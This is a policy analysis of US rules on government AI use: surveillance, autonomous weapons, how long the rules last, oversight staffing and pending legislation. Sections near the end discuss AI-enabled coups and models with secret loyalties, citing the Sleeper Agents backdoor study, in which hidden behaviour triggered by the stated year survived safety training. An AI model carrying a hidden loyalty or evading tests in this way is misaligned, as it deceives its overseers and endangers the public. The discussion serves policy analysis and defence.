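Proposals from Congress and advocates come closer to addressing that problem. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported. This would extend the directive's standard to planning software, but the bill does not explain what that judgment should involve. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

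Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends a more measurable rule that would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to time-critical defenses. Five seconds could be enough time for an operator to stop a drone that was turning toward the wrong vehicle, but not to discover that a building listed as a barracks had become a school.

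### The missing update and the new command

The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due by September 3, 2026. A search of news coverage through early December finds no report that the Pentagon has issued it. The January 2023 version is still the latest known to be public.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a version and not released it. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons, so some members of Congress should know which happened.

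Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11, worried that a 90-day rewrite would weaken testing and human judgment to field weapons faster. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", which the current version mostly leaves out. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him later that month. Horowitz was less concerned. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to put reliability first, though he thought Congress could usefully codify the human role in decisions about force.

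Meanwhile, Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and use these weapons. It is to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army, Navy and Air Force have to develop and buy equipment (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth wants engineers and troops to adapt weapons together quickly and repeatedly, with decisions and money closer to frontline units. The team setting up the command plans to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and to begin initial operations by October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon needs legislation to establish the command fully, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

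The directive applies to every part of the Pentagon, so it would cover the new command. But the duties to test weapons, train operators and submit systems for senior review fall on the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. Ordinary combatant commands are mainly responsible for using weapons as approved. If the new command develops its own weapons, the update should name it among the organizations that must submit them for review.

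Its quick cycles could also conflict with senior review. A unit that retrains a drone to recognize a new kind of target may change it enough to require two more approvals from officials in Washington. The revised directive could create a faster review for such changes, or the command could seek a waiver each time. If the command instead left the choice of target to an operator, the drone would not need senior review.

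## Would these rules stop the uses that critics fear most?

The table shows whether the rules would stop five of the uses that worry people most, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to defer to them. The first three are versions of the surveillance and weapons uses that Anthropic refused to allow, and the last two come from research on how AI could help someone seize power. The Framework is no longer in force, but it shows how far a detailed list of bans would reach. The last column assumes a contract whose only limit on use is an "any lawful use" term.

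No published analysis appears to apply all five rules to all five cases, so these verdicts are inferences from the rules' texts rather than rulings by a court or agency.

| Use | 2024 Framework | NSPM-11 | M-25-21 | Directive 3000.09 | "Any lawful use" term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model profiles millions of Americans from purchased data | Allowed, probably with safeguards | Allowed if lawful and authorized | Safeguards at civilian agencies only | Does not apply | Allowed if lawful |
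| A model tracks protesters or journalists | Banned only if protected activity is the sole basis | Banned only if unlawful or unauthorized | Safeguards at civilian agencies only | Does not apply | Banned only if unlawful |
| Drones choose and strike targets without approval | Left mostly to Directive 3000.09 | No ban | Does not apply | Allowed after tests and, usually, senior review | Allowed within the law of war |
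| AI agents replace people who might refuse an unlawful order | No general ban on replacing them | No ban on replacing them, but AI must operate lawfully | Safeguards for some civilian decisions | Weapons only; one commander's judgment may be enough | Replacement allowed, unlawful order banned |
| A model is secretly loyal to one official | No specific ban; tests might find it | Bans hidden control by companies and adversaries, not officials | No specific ban; tests might find it | Weapons only; tests might find it | No specific ban |

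None of the rules bans any of these uses outright. The Framework came closest with its ban on tracking people for their speech, but an agency could avoid that ban by citing another reason for the tracking as well.

### Why an agency can lawfully profile millions of people

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search someone's private records. In the 1970s the Supreme Court created a large exception, now called the third-party doctrine. It ruled in 1976 that bank customers had no protected privacy interest in their bank's records, and in 1979 ruled the same way about the phone numbers a person dials. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes the Court's reasoning in the 1979 case, *Smith v. Maryland*, that people cannot expect privacy in what they voluntarily give to others.

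Mobile phones made that reasoning harder to defend, since people can hardly avoid giving their location to a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of records showing which cell towers a phone used. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that were within 150 meters at the time. Google's data could place a phone within 20 meters and recorded its position about every two minutes. The Court ruled that obtaining even a couple of hours of this data was a search. It rejected the third-party doctrine for such data because people do not really share information "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It left a lower court to decide whether the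 warrant was adequate.

In both cases the police compelled a company to hand over data. The *Chatrie* majority wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information". Data brokers collect and resell personal information, and an agency that buys similar data from one makes no such demand.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) note in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that the Court did not expressly address such purchases. They argue that the Court's reasoning should cover them, because a person's privacy should not depend on whether the government paid. Laperruque has compared the practice to police without a warrant paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key, and Resch repeats the analogy in *Surveillance for Sale*. The government can answer that a landlord sells access to someone else's home, while a broker sells records it holds itself.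 Courts have not settled which side is right, and they may take years to do so because agencies buy data in secret and few people can prove that a purchase included theirs.

### What the intelligence agencies say about buying data

ODNI's declassified report on commercially available information (2022), by a panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, explains how the intelligence community's rules permit these purchases. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, still governs intelligence work. Section 2.3 requires each agency's procedures to let it collect publicly available information about Americans. The procedures define "publicly available" to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". A database of phone locations that any advertiser can buy therefore counts as publicly available, just as a newspaper does.

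The procedures can even push agencies toward buying data. They tell intelligence officers to use the least intrusive method that works, and the CIA's version counts collecting public information among the least intrusive. But the panel pointed out that buying a large dataset might invade more people's privacy than spying on one suspect.

The panel noted that under *Carpenter*, police generally need probable cause to get one person's long-term location records from a phone company, yet the same kind of information about millions of Americans is "openly for sale to the general public". The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* to require a warrant for buying or using such data. The panel took no position on whether the agency was right, but suggested several legal theories that might support it, including that the seller shares the privacy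 interest and can consent alone. *Chatrie* weakens any theory that relies on the third-party doctrine for location data, but it does not clearly defeat the consent argument.

Agencies do need an authorized intelligence purpose, and the CIA may not collect information about Americans solely to monitor their exercise of First Amendment rights. The Defense Intelligence Agency also kept U.S. location data separate and let staff search it only with approval from its lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders. It had given permission five times in two and a half years. But that was the agency's own policy, which a later director could loosen.

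These datasets can be very revealing even without names. The panel cited a New York Times investigation based on more than 50 billion location records from over 12 million phones. Reporters identified people in the data within minutes and followed President Trump's movements through a Secret Service agent's phone. According to The Record, former CIA deputy director Michael Morell said that if spies had gathered some of the information now on sale, "we'd keep it in a safe".

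The panel also found that the intelligence community did not know how much of this data it was buying. A 2021 attempt to find out had not produced reliable results. ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) announced a system for cataloguing purchases and stricter handling of "sensitive" data. It acknowledged that advanced analytic tools, including AI, increased privacy risks, but it did not mention a warrant requirement.

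With a frontier model, an agency could use the data to write a page on the religion, health, debts and friends of each of millions of people, and update it every week. Analysts could always have worked out where one phone was at night, matched the address to property records and read the owner's browsing history, but they could not have done this for millions of people. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that using Claude for mass surveillance could lead to "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to Judge Lin's August 2026 order. That could happen even if the official who set the task had a narrow and legitimate purpose.

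### Section 702 as it stands now

Agencies can also draw on Americans' messages that they collected while spying on foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let them require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. If an American emails a target, the agencies get that email too. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

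Section 702 of FISA expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. The surveillance court reportedly approved the program for a year in March, and existing approvals stay valid until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that this allows collection until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an order for each target and probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to revive the program through the annual defense bill before Democrats, who would probably reform it, take over the majority. Negotiators had not agreed on this by November 18.

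The main dispute is over searching the collected messages for a particular American. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), a federal district court held in 2025 that searching for an American does require a warrant, although the surveillance court has taken the opposite view. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats defend the program by citing more than 50 reforms that Congress made in 2024. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but a model might read far more in response to each search than an agent would.

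Even if section 702 lapsed, an agency could still build profiles with data purchased from brokers, because those sales do not depend on the law. More than 25 civil society groups asked Congress in November to require warrants for searching the section 702 database and to restrict government purchases from brokers. A bill called the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would address the purchases directly.

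### Applying the rules to bulk profiling

NSPM-11's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance does little to stop the project, because the purchase is lawful, or at least not clearly unlawful. A senior official can authorize the project, and the agency's lawyers can cite Executive Order 12333 as its legal basis. An "any lawful use" term has the same result, because it permits whatever the lawyers conclude is lawful.

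The Framework would have added some protection but would not have banned such profiling. It barred agencies from choosing people solely for their speech or religion, but an agency that profiled everyone would not be doing that. It also banned inferring someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, but a model could infer both from visits to a mosque or a party office. If the agency used the profiles to decide whom to investigate, the project would probably count as high-impact, and the agency would have to assess its risks and test it for bias. If the agency only stored the profiles in case it needed them later, it could argue that they were not yet the basis for any decision.

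M-25-21 could require similar checks if a civilian agency used the profiles to make decisions about people. But it does not apply to national security systems, and its minimum practices are voluntary for intelligence agencies, which are the most likely buyers.

### Protesters and journalists

The law gives people more protection when an agency singles them out for what they say. The First Amendment restricts retaliation against critics, and the Privacy Act generally bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. An official who ordered a model to track everyone who had criticized the president would probably break the law, and would therefore also violate NSPM-11 and an "any lawful use" term.

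Officials rarely need to say that they are targeting people solely for protesting or reporting. They could say that they were looking for people who might turn violent at a march, or for the government employee who leaked a document to a reporter. The Framework's ban would not have stopped either search if the agency had any reason beyond the protest or the reporting. The loss of the ban also matters less at the CIA than it might seem, because the agency's own guidelines contain a similar ban that also uses the word "solely".

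Under M-25-21, a civilian police agency would have to test tools that monitor social media or recognize faces in public. But accurate software can pass every test and still be used to track people who have done nothing wrong, because the minimum practices do not require the agency to have a reason to suspect them.

*Chatrie* helps people at a protest if police demand location data from a phone company or app. Laperruque and Ringrose note that it does not settle whether police need a warrant to identify the same crowd by face recognition. The advisers' 2022 report had warned that an agency could use purchased data to identify every person at a rally.

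Agencies have also broken clearer rules than these. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff searched surveillance databases more than 278,000 times without meeting legal standards, according to an encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The subjects included protesters, people involved in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, journalists and campaign donors. The rules already forbade these searches, but enforcement failed to prevent them.

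### Drones that strike without approval

Directive 3000.09 is the only rule in the table written for this case. It permits such drones once they have passed their tests and a senior review, though the review can be waived. M-25-21 does not apply because it excludes national security systems, and AI built into a weapon is part of one.

The Framework left weapons to the directive, but its restriction on AI casualty estimates, which covered "identifying the presence of noncombatants", might have overlapped with the directive. A drone that checked an area for civilians by itself would seem to be making such an estimate without the oversight by trained staff that the Framework required. The Framework did not specify which rule would take precedence, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent restriction.

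The law of war still applies under an "any lawful use" term. A commander may not aim at civilians or accept civilian deaths that are excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules cover drone strikes, but they do not expressly require a person to approve each one. A developer worried mainly that its model will misidentify targets therefore gets tests and reviews from the government, but no promise that a person will check each target.

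### AI agents in place of people who might refuse

Governments have always needed many people to carry out an illegal order, and some have refused. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. American service members have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. It describes three ways AI could make coups easier: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, or a small group could gain exclusive access to powerful abilities in areas such as weapons design and hacking. It argues that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, because the plotters would need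 few human supporters.

The argument depends on AI that can do most of the work of an army or a government department, including the physical work. Current systems cannot do that, and if robots replaced troops gradually, the remaining human troops would still have weapons. But agencies are already introducing AI agents, and a rule would be easier to write before agencies depend on them.

The Framework had no general rule of this kind, although it reserved final immigration decisions for people. Its category for uses affecting federal staff covered AI that helped decide whom to hire or fire, but not AI that took over the work of departing staff. It required agencies to protect staff who reported misuse, but this helps only if staff are there to see the misuse. Its definition of high-impact uses included risks to "democratic values". An agency could have cited that phrase to put safeguards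 on a project to replace, say, thousands of military staff officers with AI agents, though the Framework's list of examples did not mention such work.

NSPM-11 never requires a military AI agent to refuse a plainly illegal order, though a lawyer could argue that two of its provisions imply such a duty. It defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", which suggests that people must stay in charge and act lawfully. It also requires AI to operate lawfully. But the memorandum demands that systems be steerable and that no company be able to prevent their use, and an official could cite those demands against a model that refused.

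Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force, but it sets no minimum number of them. One commander could comply while using a thousand drones to do what would have required a thousand people willing to shoot.

An "any lawful use" term forbids an agency from using a model to carry out an unlawful order, but it lets the agency use the model to replace the people who might have refused that order, because each replacement is lawful. By the time officials break the contract, those people are gone, and the developer can only complain to the same officials.

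### A model secretly loyal to one official

A model with a secret loyalty would work normally until it had a chance to help whoever it was loyal to. It might leave damaging documents out of an investigator's search results or pass one official's orders to drones without recording them.

NSPM-11 requires that companies and adversaries not be able to disable a fielded system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer's chief executive who planted a loyalty in a model would probably violate that rule. The rule may not cover an official who did the same inside an agency, because the official is neither a company nor, in the ordinary sense, an adversary. If a company changed the model at that official's request, it could claim that the government knew and approved. The memorandum does not specify who must know, so requiring approval from several offices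 would close this gap.

The ban on building in "ideological bias" might also apply, but loyalty to a person is not obviously an ideology. An "any lawful use" term would ban using the model to commit crimes, but it does not address how the model was trained.

The other rules depend on testing, which could catch a crude loyalty, but a well-hidden one is much harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. A loyalty that appeared only during a constitutional crisis could similarly go undetected in every test run in an ordinary year.

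Davidson and his coauthors recommend auditing AI models for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. NSPM-11 also favors several suppliers, though mainly to get better models and avoid depending on one company. Using several suppliers would make it harder for one model with a secret loyalty to control every critical system, but it would not help if one official had authority over all the models after delivery.

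### Is a seizure of power already illegal?

The rules in the table mostly protect individuals. They cover whether an agency may watch someone, whether software judges someone fairly, and whether a weapon hits the right target. But a seizure of power can begin without wronging anyone in particular. If an agency replaces a thousand clerks with AI agents that answer to one official, the clerks and the public may have no legal complaint, but the official gains far more control. Amodei's January 2026 essay, which Judge Lin's order summarizes, called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", but even Anthropic's two contractual limits did not name a seizure of power.

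Protecting individuals still makes a coup harder. Plotters need to find and silence their opponents, and bans on political surveillance and censorship hinder both. The Framework also contained one rule about the structure of power. It required a person in the loop for critical steps in a nuclear decision, whether or not anyone could show that a machine would harm them. Officials could write a similar rule for domestic force or for control over large numbers of AI agents.

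The rules arguably do not need to prohibit using AI for a coup, because existing law already forbids coups. The Constitution ends a president's term on a fixed date and bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Seditious conspiracy and rebellion are federal crimes, and the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the military from enforcing civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. Adding "overthrowing the government" to a list of banned AI uses would not make it any more illegal. NSPM-11 and an "any lawful use" term both incorporate these laws, which outrank a presidential memorandum.

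The reply is right about what the law forbids, but those laws depend on people to enforce them. A prosecutor has to bring charges, a judge has to rule, and soldiers and officials have to obey the ruling. Criminal penalties also deter people from helping because they fear prison, but an AI agent has no such fear. The deterrent is weaker for a president, since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. A president can also pardon helpers for federal crimes.

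*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that AI agents should be built to refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to. This would be hardest when the law itself is in dispute. If two candidates claimed to have won an election and each had a supporting legal opinion, an agent would need some way to decide whose orders were lawful. A rule could instead require agents to stop and refer such orders to officials in more than one branch of government, which would again involve some people who might refuse.

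## Do such rules survive a change of administration?

Presidential terms last four years, so a two-year defense contract that starts on a random date has an even chance of extending into the next term. The White House changed parties after five of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024. A developer that relies on government rules during such a contract therefore depends partly on what the next president does with them.

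### How long the AI rules have lasted

Most of the AI rules have faced only one change of president, on January 20, 2025.

| Rule | In force | Lifespan | Time after the inauguration before repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI | October 30, 2023 to January 20, 2025 | 448 days | None |
| M-24-10, OMB's first rules for agencies | March 28, 2024 to April 3, 2025 | 371 days | 73 days |
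| NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework | October 24, 2024 to June 5, 2026 | 589 days | 501 days |
| Directive 3000.09 | Since November 21, 2012 | 14 years | Still in force |

These figures measure how long a document lasted, which can differ from how long its contents did. OMB replaced M-24-10 quickly but kept many of its practices in some form, so a civilian agency that had started testing its software could mostly continue. NSM-25 lasted longer, but NSPM-11 kept none of the Framework's nine bans in the same form.

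NSM-25 lasted 88 days under the president who signed it and another 501 under his successor, who put it up for re-evaluation within days of taking office. It may have survived that long because agencies found it useful, or because the White House had other priorities. Either way, officials who had to build compliance systems for the Framework in 2025 knew the president might soon scrap it, which gave them a good reason to go slowly.

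M-25-21, the OMB memorandum that replaced M-24-10, had been in force for 611 days on December 5, 2026. It has outlasted NSM-25, but the presidency has not changed hands since OMB issued it.

Directive 3000.09 has survived three handovers between presidents of different parties. Biden's Pentagon rewrote it in 2023, and Trump's has kept that version so far, although the update ordered by NSPM-11 is overdue. NSPM-11 also requires agency heads to review their own AI guidance every year, so a developer could face new rules without a change of president.

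### Older rules on national security

Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work, has been in force since December 1981. President Ford issued the first order of this kind in 1976, President Carter replaced it in 1978, and President Reagan replaced Carter's with the current one. Later presidents of both parties have all kept Reagan's order, though George W. Bush amended it three times. The quick turnover of AI rules since 2023 might be a similar early phase.

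Presidents have repeatedly changed the rules on drone strikes. In May 2013, President Obama signed guidance for strikes outside active war zones. It required near certainty that no civilians would die, and the target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Trump replaced it in October 2017 with rules that dropped the imminent-threat test and left more decisions to commanders. Biden suspended those rules on his first day in office and signed stricter ones in October 2022. Trump loosened the limits again in early 2025, according to news reports.

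Policy on antipersonnel landmines has changed direction even more often. President Clinton set a goal of joining the international ban, and Bush dropped it in 2004. Obama barred the use of these mines outside the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. Hegseth reportedly reversed Biden's policy in December 2025. Military practice changed much less. Between the 1991 Gulf War and Biden's 2022 decision, the only reported American use of such mines was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.

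The limits on interrogation, by contrast, moved from an executive order into law. On January 22, 2009, Obama ordered every agency, including the CIA, to use only the techniques listed in the Army's interrogation manual. In 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to put the same limit into the annual defense bill, which became law that November. Trump had campaigned on bringing back waterboarding, and a draft order that leaked in January 2017 would have started a review of the interrogation rules. He never signed it, and by then going beyond the manual would have required a new law.

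### What the lasting rules have in common

Agencies benefit from both Executive Order 12333 and Directive 3000.09. The intelligence order limits spying on Americans, but it is also the main public authority for much of what the agencies do, so revoking it would leave them without a clear basis for routine work. The weapons directive gives program managers a known route to approval. Obama's drone guidance mostly took options away from commanders, so they had less reason to defend it.

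Both documents are also worded loosely enough for very different presidents to accept. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" can mean a person approving every shot or releasing a drone for two hours. Agencies have read Executive Order 12333 as letting them buy phone location data, which did not exist in 1981. Neither document became a campaign issue, whereas each party brought up landmines and drone strikes when describing the other's foreign policy.

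Officials are more likely to repeal a rule that blocks a use they want than one that leaves them discretion, so the rules most likely to last may be the ones that do the least to replace a developer's own limits. The interrogation rule was both strict and durable, but Congress had made it a statute before a president who disliked it took office.

The cases are few and hand-picked, however. They are well known because something dramatic happened to them or because they are unusually old, and nobody outside the government can count the classified directives that lasted or disappeared. Each case has other possible explanations. Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, opposed torture and told him so, which might have been enough to prevent a return to waterboarding even without the 2015 law. Directive 3000.09 may have lasted partly because it rarely constrained anyone.

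The ban on political assassination also fits this pattern poorly. Ford imposed it by executive order in 1976, and it survives as a single strict sentence in Executive Order 12333, though no statute backs it. It has lasted in large part because of how government lawyers have read it.

### How a rule can weaken while its text stays the same

Government lawyers have long held that killing an enemy in an armed conflict or in self-defense is not assassination. On that reading, a president can order a drone strike on a named person while the ban on assassination remains in place. The reading may well be legally correct, but public discussion of what the ban allowed came mostly after the strikes had begun.

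Government lawyers can go further and conclude that the rule does not bind the president at all. In December 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse described secret Justice Department opinions he had read while studying Bush's surveillance program. He said one of them held that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it, not violated it, and does not have to publish the change. If that is right, a presidential memorandum on AI could stay on the White House website for years after the president had stopped following it.

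Presidents have also kept a rule in force while exempting the places where it mattered most. Obama's 2013 drone guidance reportedly did not apply its imminent-threat requirement to CIA strikes in Pakistan, where the agency had carried out most of its strikes. In March 2017, Trump exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from the guidance by declaring them areas of active hostilities, but the guidance stayed in force for another seven months. In November 2024, Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine but left in place his landmine policy, which ruled out most transfers.

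Secrecy makes such changes hard to spot. The government released the 2013 drone guidance in August 2016, after a lawsuit, and the 2017 rules in 2021, after Biden had suspended them. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex. If the annex changed what a published rule meant, a developer's cleared employees could not tell the public or most of their colleagues.

A waiver is easier to detect if someone has to report it. The 2024 Framework would have made at least the number of waivers public, so a sharp rise would have been a warning. Each of these methods for weakening a rule also leaves some trace inside the government, such as a legal memo, a list of exempt countries or a missing test report, but the trace matters only if someone has the job of looking for it.

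### Fewer people to check compliance

Since January 2025, the administration has removed or shrunk much of that workforce. Few of these people worked mainly on AI, but the AI rules relied on them because the rules created almost no inspector positions of their own.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs. In January 2025, Trump fired its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican. The board needs three members to open new investigations or issue reports as a board. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the firings were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

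On January 24, 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, including the Pentagon's. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025, a federal judge found that the firings broke that law but did not reinstate the watchdogs, partly because the president could give the notice and fire them again. The offices still exist under acting or new leaders, who know how their predecessors lost their jobs. That same month, Hegseth ordered changes to how military inspectors general handle complaints and said there would be no more anonymous ones, arguing that frivolous complaints had made commanders afraid to lead. A soldier who wants to report that a commander is misusing a model now has to weigh the risk of giving their name.

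Military lawyers review new weapons and advise commanders on whether a strike is lawful, so an "any lawful use" term depends heavily on their advice. In February 2025, Hegseth fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. In September 2025, the Pentagon approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. That November, news outlets reported that the senior lawyer at the command running strikes on suspected drug boats had doubted that the strikes were legal, and that more senior officials had overruled him. Overruling a lawyer is not improper in itself, but because it can happen, a developer can infer little from the fact that a use went through legal review.

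The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

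The Department of Homeland Security also cut nearly all the staff of its civil rights office in March 2025. After a lawsuit, it said the office would keep performing its legally required duties. In March, the Pentagon moved to close the offices that worked on reducing civilian deaths, which might otherwise have studied how targeting software handles schools and hospitals.

None of these changes altered the text of Directive 3000.09 or, while it lasted, the Framework. The Pentagon would say that it has removed duplication and that commanders are still responsible for following the rules. That could be true of some of the cuts, and no public evidence shows that a particular AI system missed a test because of them. But a smaller testing office has to choose which weapons to examine closely, and more of those weapons will use AI.

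The best public evidence on compliance has come from outside the executive branch. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog, which the president cannot dismiss at will, reported that Pentagon projects did not always follow the department's own AI guidelines. Its staff can look at a sample of projects every year or so, but they cannot be present when an officer decides whether a system needs review.

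### What Congress has already enacted

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report to it on autonomous weapons when officials change Directive 3000.09, approve a weapon or waive the senior review. The waiver reporting requirement is in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls it the most comprehensive defense authorization act for AI so far.

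These requirements make it harder for the Pentagon to gut the directive in secret, but the Pentagon can still rewrite it. In a June letter to the House and Senate armed services committees, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the Pentagon can change the directive at any time "with no vote in Congress".

On nuclear weapons, Congress has gone a little further. The act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision partly overlaps with the Framework's nuclear ban and has remained in effect after the ban ended. But it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should" and sets no penalty or procedure.

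### The bills of 2026

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic pushed Congress toward binding limits. On June 8, 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defense spending and armed services panels, introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Coons's office linked the bill to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" companies over their safeguards.

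According to *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), a summary from the senator's office, the bill would make it statutory policy for the Pentagon to use AI and autonomy as fully as practicable. But operators would have to be able to monitor a system, notice unintended behavior and switch the system off by hand. The Pentagon would sort autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into two risk tiers and match human oversight to the tier. The bill would also ban the use of military AI for mass surveillance of "persons inside the United States", which covers noncitizens whom some of NSPM-11's language leaves out.

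Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft's AI rules largely follow the Coons-Reed bill and borrow heavily from another bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted these rules into the base text, so they did not depend on a close party-line vote.

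The draft would turn Directive 3000.09's review process into law. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, it includes standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central repository for incident reports. It goes beyond the directive in several places. Operators would need a way to stop a system and take manual control, and systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. After a strike like the one in Minab, investigators could use such records to learn whether software had proposed the target and on what data, provided the law covered that software.

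The nuclear rule would go further than current law by categorically forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still be narrower than the old Framework's ban, which also covered the warning and advice that reach the president beforehand. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

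Sources differ somewhat on how strong the surveillance limit is. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association judged the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. A broad ban with little detail would leave Pentagon lawyers to decide, for instance, whether a database of purchased phone locations "profiles" anyone before an analyst searches it. The rules are also written for the military, so they would not cover the FBI or the CIA.

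A bipartisan House bill addresses targeting software more directly. Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act on July 17. For the first five years, commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is the most concrete rule in any of these bills, and it would at least slow down an officer approving a long list on trust. It might not catch a bad entry, though, because the non-AI source could be an outdated military database.

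The same bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal strikes. Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, and an operator who watches a swarm of drones and could stop it is arguably providing oversight, even if nobody approves any particular strike. Jacobs's office describes the aim as meaningful human oversight in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but the word "meaningful" would help only if it were in the text of the law.

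Other proposals deal with the companies. In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* on a bill that would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Senate committee's draft has a section on much the same subject, with a title that refers to insider threat reporting. The full list of sections, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also includes one on a new command for robotic and autonomous systems and one that repeals existing reporting requirements. Congress can therefore both add and remove oversight in the same annual bill.

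### The defense act for fiscal 2027

As of December 3, 2026, none of this was law. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the defense bill on July 14 because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that tied it to a disputed bill on voter identification (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The dispute over the AI rules played little part in either vote.

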